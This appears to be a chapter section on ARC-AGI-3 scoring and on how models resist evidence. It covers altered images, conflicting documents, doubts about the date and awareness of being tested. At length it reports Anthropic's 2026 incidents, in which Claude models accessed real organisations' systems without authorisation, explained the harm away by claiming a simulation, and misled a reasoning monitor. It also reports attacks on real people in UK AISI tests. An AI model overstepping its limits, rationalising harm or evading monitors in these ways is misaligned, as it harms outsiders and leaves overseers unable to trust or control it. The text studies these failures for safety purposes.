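The third version, released in March 2026, replaces fixed examples with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The player chooses its own evidence, like the agents in the earlier section on exploration. To make preparation harder, the designers built private games that differ from the published ones.

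The score measures how few actions the player needs. If a is the number of actions a system takes to finish a level and h is the human baseline, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

Ten people tried each game for the first time, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranked performer among those who finished it, such as the third-best of five. A system that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count more, and unfinished levels score zero.

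A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each new screen and determines what it can remember. The foundation avoids specialised harnesses in its official scores because they can contain human knowledge about the games. It cites one that researchers developed using three public games. In one game outside those three, this harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another, the score stayed at 0.

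The table separates results from ARC Prize's common set-up from those using its Provider Adapter, which supports features that a model's developer provides. All scores are for the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Model | Reported | Common set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.40% | |
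| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.20% | |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 0.10% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By September 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

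ARC Prize's common set-up, called the Standard harness, lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In July 2026 OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that similar features in its own harness tripled its scores. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

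These features help the model access what it has already seen and worked out, but give it no extra information about the game. A player that forgets why an earlier move failed has to learn the same thing again. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, even with its reasoning setting turned off, compared with 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. Much of its difficulty under the Standard harness was therefore probably in keeping and using evidence, not in learning the rules from it. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models from different developers, while the Provider Adapter shows more of what a complete system can do.

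ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It says the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and tracked them in its own shorthand. This is good evidence that a current system can find accurate rules from little experience. It doesn't show that the system started with only the core knowledge a person has, because its developers could have trained it on many similar games.

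## When a model's expectations resist the evidence before it

A player new to a game has few expectations to give up, but training can leave a model with strong ones about more familiar settings. When evidence conflicts with those expectations, the model may misreport it or explain it away. Resisting evidence isn't always an error, because a learner with good reason to expect one thing should need strong evidence to accept another. But the expectation may be badly founded, and a model may also state one expectation and act on something else.

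### Altered pictures and contradictory documents

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked leading models of early 2025 to count the stripes or legs. The models were right about 17 per cent of the time on average, and most of their wrong answers were the correct number for the unaltered object. Telling them to check their answers, or to rely on the picture alone, raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

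Suppose a model expects one animal in a million to have a fifth leg, and it finds evidence in a picture that is a thousand times as probable if the animal has five legs as if it has four. The odds still favour four legs by a thousand to one. Favouring four legs is sensible for ordinary photographs, where a tail that looks like a leg is much more common than a fifth leg. It fails on Vo and colleagues' pictures because the model's prior doesn't match how often extra legs appear in them.

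Removing the background helped much more than the instructions did, raising accuracy by about 21 points. So the models may often have recognised the animal from its surroundings and given the usual number without counting. If so, they never obtained the evidence that could have corrected them. Newer models may count better.

Models change their answers more readily when the evidence is a written document. *ClashEval* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, 2024) tested six language models on more than 1,200 questions with accompanying documents, some altered to contain a wrong answer. Models that had answered correctly without the document still adopted its wrong answer more than 60 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the wrong answer was far from the truth, and more often when their confidence in their original answer was low.

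A Bayesian would accept a document's figure in some cases and reject it in others, depending on how plausible the figure was beforehand. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct dose of a drug being 20 milligrams, 0.02 to 30 and 0.0001 to 300. It expects a document to state the correct dose 95 per cent of the time and any particular wrong dose 1 per cent of the time. If the document gives 30 milligrams, the weight for 30 is 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 and the weight for 20 is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the model should accept the document's figure by about two to one. If the document gives 300 milligrams, the weight for its figure is only 0.000095, and the model should reject it by about 95 to one.

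Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models readily accepted a coherent document that contradicted what they had learned, but when shown documents on both sides, they tended to favour the one that agreed with their memory. A Bayesian would also trust the source that agreed with its other information, so this preference is not necessarily confirmation bias. A high rate of resistance is not a fault in itself, because a model that never resisted a document would believe every false one.

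### Doubting the date

People use a language model after the date its training text ends. If use is spread evenly from 6 to 24 months after that date, the average gap is 15 months. The model should therefore expect the current date to be later than the end of its training text, but models sometimes treat that end date as the present.

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an early version of Google's Gemini 3 that would not accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, it dismissed them as fakes, and it changed its answer only when he switched on its search tool. A model that is certain of the year can only explain a page with a later date as a mistake or a forgery, so more such pages strengthen its belief that someone is deceiving it.

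Doubt about the current date can contribute to serious errors. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 treated a system date in 2026 as proof that its surroundings were staged, although the date was correct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one model that, working in June 2026, suggested it might be inside a sealed, future-dated copy of the world, and another that argued genuine security certificates would carry dates in 2025. These cases show that the error persists in 2026 models, but Anthropic doesn't report how often its models doubt the date.

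### Expecting a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both how well models can tell tests from real use and how inclined they are to do so. The two can differ, since a model may answer correctly when asked but rarely bring it up unprompted.

Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model they studied could pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time when given one transcript from a test and one from real use. People managed about 92 per cent. Anthropic reported that year on how often a model remarks on being in a test, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in about 13 per cent of one set of automated safety audits.

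Training can make models remark more often that they are being tested. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking. The rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the model's written reasoning also mentioned tests more often. When the researchers edited the reasoning to include such mentions, covert acts became rarer, and when they removed the mentions, covert acts became more common. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model expecting a test, and might not carry over to ordinary use. The British government's AI Security Institute lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of its own sabotage tests.

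A model that expects to be in a test can also behave worse, if it treats simulated people and systems as things it cannot hurt. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations and suspects that this biases its models towards concluding they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. This would fit the earlier result that a model trained on a mixture of tasks tends to expect that mixture.

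Anthropic looked for training episodes in which a model excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In certain computer-use tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 was 0.65 per cent early in training and 0.14 per cent late in training. At the same late stage, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had rates of 0.21 per cent and 0.022 per cent. The models were right that the websites in these tasks were simulated, but they wrongly treated this as permission.

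### How much evidence should be enough

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation. It then meets a series of clues, each twice as probable in reality as in a simulation and each independent of the others. After n clues, the odds on a simulation are

99 / 2^n

Six clues bring the odds of a simulation down to 99 to 64, which still favours it. The seventh brings them to 99 to 128, making reality more likely.

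But suppose the agent expects any simulation to be perfect, so that every clue is equally probable in both cases. Each clue multiplies the odds by one, so after a million clues they are still 99 to 1. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its data cannot distinguish between the hypotheses.

Even a modest belief in perfect simulations can have this effect. If a share s of the possible simulations is perfect, and the clues are certain to appear in reality and in perfect simulations, the odds become

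99 × [ s + (1 − s) / 2^n ]

If s is 0.1, seven clues leave the odds at about 10.6 to 1, and no number of clues can bring them below 9.9 to 1. The clues can overturn the agent's opinion only if s is less than 1/99, because at 1/99 or above, the perfect simulations alone start with at least as much probability as reality.

The agent's choice should depend on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the odds. If harming outsiders is a thousand times as bad as failing the exercise, the agent should hold back even at odds of 99 to 1 that nobody is there to be hurt, just as a smoke alarm should ring at a 1 in 100 chance of fire. An agent that goes ahead must be either extremely confident or not very concerned about harm.

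### Anthropic's incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse.

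In its July account, Anthropic explained that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed they were in a simulation. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

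Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. After further experiments, it attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which it has studied less closely. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated outside systems as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. It had tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

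### Replaying Mythos 5's run

The most serious incident that Anthropic studied in depth involved Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions and affected 15 outside systems. Researchers cannot observe what the model would have done with different evidence in the original run, but they can estimate it by cutting the transcript at some point, editing what the model has seen, letting it continue many times and counting the outcomes.

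Separate copies of Mythos 5 received outputs from the run without the history that led up to them, and judged 79 per cent to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only about 1 per cent of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation after 72 per cent of actions and did not address the question after 27 per cent.

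The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. That share fell to about 60 per cent, and then to about 15 per cent by action 250. The answers also depended on who seemed likely to read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

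Another experiment changed the evidence just before the model committed to the plan. About 11 per cent of the unedited replays contained a statement that the target might be real. Adding technical details typical of a real system raised this to 88 per cent. But the model took actions outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those details. Changing the evidence earlier, when the model was only exploring, didn't clearly change its actions either.

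The 88 per cent figure is the share of replays in which the model mentioned that its target could be real, not the probability it gave to that possibility. A model whose estimate rose from 1 to 10 per cent might begin to mention the possibility and still expect a simulation. In a related test, the added evidence raised the share of answers acknowledging effects on real people or systems only from 10 to 17 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

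The researchers then inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a copy made for the exercise. Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan after reading this line. In 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminders of the rules lost much of their effect within a few steps. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when an instruction to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, in 55 per cent when it had taken one further step since the reminder, and in 40 per cent when it had taken three. The instruction was still in the model's context each time, and nothing had made it less valid. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two models it studied in depth.

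### Two models that went wrong differently

The internal research model spent far longer considering whether the internet it had reached was real. It ran tests, wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was almost the same as the fictional target's and the test network could reach it.

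| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it described its target | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Outputs judged real when shown singly | 79% | 66% | Not reported |
| Outputs it called real during the run | 1% | 31% | Not reported |
| What reliably stopped the original attack in replays | An explicit statement that the system was real | The same conclusion placed in its own reasoning | A forceful note that access was prohibited |

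The research model's percentages cover only the period when it was debating the question, so they are not directly comparable with those for Mythos 5, but they point to a similar problem. When the researchers replayed the debate, the model concluded in 75 per cent of cases that it was in a simulation. When they asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it always conceded at least part of the criticism, and in 28 per cent of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real.

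The model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, was probably lucky. In replays from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

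The researchers also replayed the research model's run from the point where its target went offline, this time telling it that it could end the task without a penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, it ended the task within four steps. Much of its readiness to conclude that it was in a simulation may therefore have come from having a task that it could neither finish nor leave.

More evidence that its target was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model acted against the target in 69 per cent of unedited replays and in 67 per cent after the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent. The model already accepted that the company was real, so it needed evidence about permission instead. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays,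 but when the researchers asked who had authorised its actions, it always conceded that nobody had.

### A strong prior, a biased reading or a pretext

Mythos 5 had reasons to strongly expect a simulation from the start. It had read in its prompt that it was offline, the exercise had begun in a fictional setting, and many of its training tasks had been simulated. The separate copies did not have this background, so the gap between 79 per cent and 1 per cent is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A Bayesian who was confident of a simulation could also conclude that almost every output probably came from one, while still counting each output as slight evidence for reality.

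Such a Bayesian would still have to add up the pieces of evidence, and the run contained many more than seven. One who expected perfect simulations would have no reason to change its mind or grow more confident. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less and less often as evidence that the situation was real accumulated, which is hard to explain by a strong prior alone.

Biased interpretation explains this decline better, because the decline began soon after the model committed to a plan. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called this figure a hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent without any new evidence. At either probability, an agent that considered harm to outsiders a thousand times as bad as failure would have stopped. Across many such exchanges, Mythos 5 withdrew its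 earlier admission of possible harm 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

The model's stated belief may instead have been a pretext, with little influence on its actions. Some internal measurements support this, as do the replays in which added evidence changed what the model said but not what it did. Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences to check 234 actions where the model's reasoning had referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19 per cent), the tool produced a description implying that the surroundings were real. But the tool can make things up, and Anthropic regards this evidence as weak. The belief must also have had some influence, because the explicit statement that the system was live stopped the original plan every time.

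In a separate incident, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, so the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents was not a factor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to compromise a real software project.

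Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied simulated versions of this test at UK AISI. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

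According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute's researchers edited the summary of the model's earlier actions to state that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. None of the model's invalid arguments wrongly concluded that a target was real, whereas careless reasoning would produce some errors in each direction. A strong prior could explain why the errors were one-sided, but not why the model attacked people it had just described as real.

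This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an explicit statement stopped the original plan. The momentum effect may explain part of the difference. Anthropic placed its statement in the output the model had just read, whereas information in a summary may lose influence as the model continues to act. The two teams also studied different attacks, so their results need not agree.

The explanation that best fits the evidence for Mythos 5 is biased interpretation combined with too little concern about harm. The model's strong prior explains why a simulation seemed plausible to begin with, and it made the biased arguments easier to construct. It is harder to assess whether the simulation claim was a pretext, because a model that has argued itself into a belief can produce the same text as one that merely states it. Opus 4.7 shows that a model can cause similar harm even when it recognizes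 that its target is real.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advised outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This advice does not depend on which of these explanations is right. A false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to distrust what it sees, while an instruction applies whatever the model believes, although the reminder experiment suggests that the instruction's influence may fade during a long run.

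### Newer models and the limits of replays

Anthropic built simulated exercises that could not be solved within the rules and tested eight of its models on them. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

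In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 24 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but argued that the people were bots or actors. The whole exercise was simulated, so the models were partly or entirely right, and the test cannot show whether they would have reached the same conclusion about a real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because models also write this when it is false.

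It is also unclear why newer models do better. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in replays from one point in the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being in a test.

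One Anthropic experiment does show an effect of training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 from the same intermediate point and had another model grade their biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (worst). The average was 5.2 at the starting point and 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The version with more alignment training, which includes tasks that reward only accepting failure, scored 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers this a mistake. The comparison does not rule out evaluation awareness, since the graded scenarios were also simulated.

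A model's stated belief can also mislead the systems that supervise it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident when it could read the model's reasoning. When the researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent. Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor as well.

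All of Anthropic's experiments have limits. The replays keep the earlier part of the run, so the model may continue harmful behaviour simply because its history already contains some. In longer replays, another model invents the outputs. Language models graded most of the results, and the answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the reminder experiment, and less confident in any single percentage.

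These findings also come from a company studying its own products. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and employees for a separate investigation. Two METR publications from autumn 2026 address other questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's August risk report and had no access to the incident transcripts under the new agreement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a November report concerned the speed of Anthropic's research and was separate from the incident investigation. Anthropic has since released a newer model, Mythos 5.2. The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger thezvi, includes the model's propensity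 to publish harmful material to public software registries, a behaviour that Anthropic's earlier testing had not anticipated.
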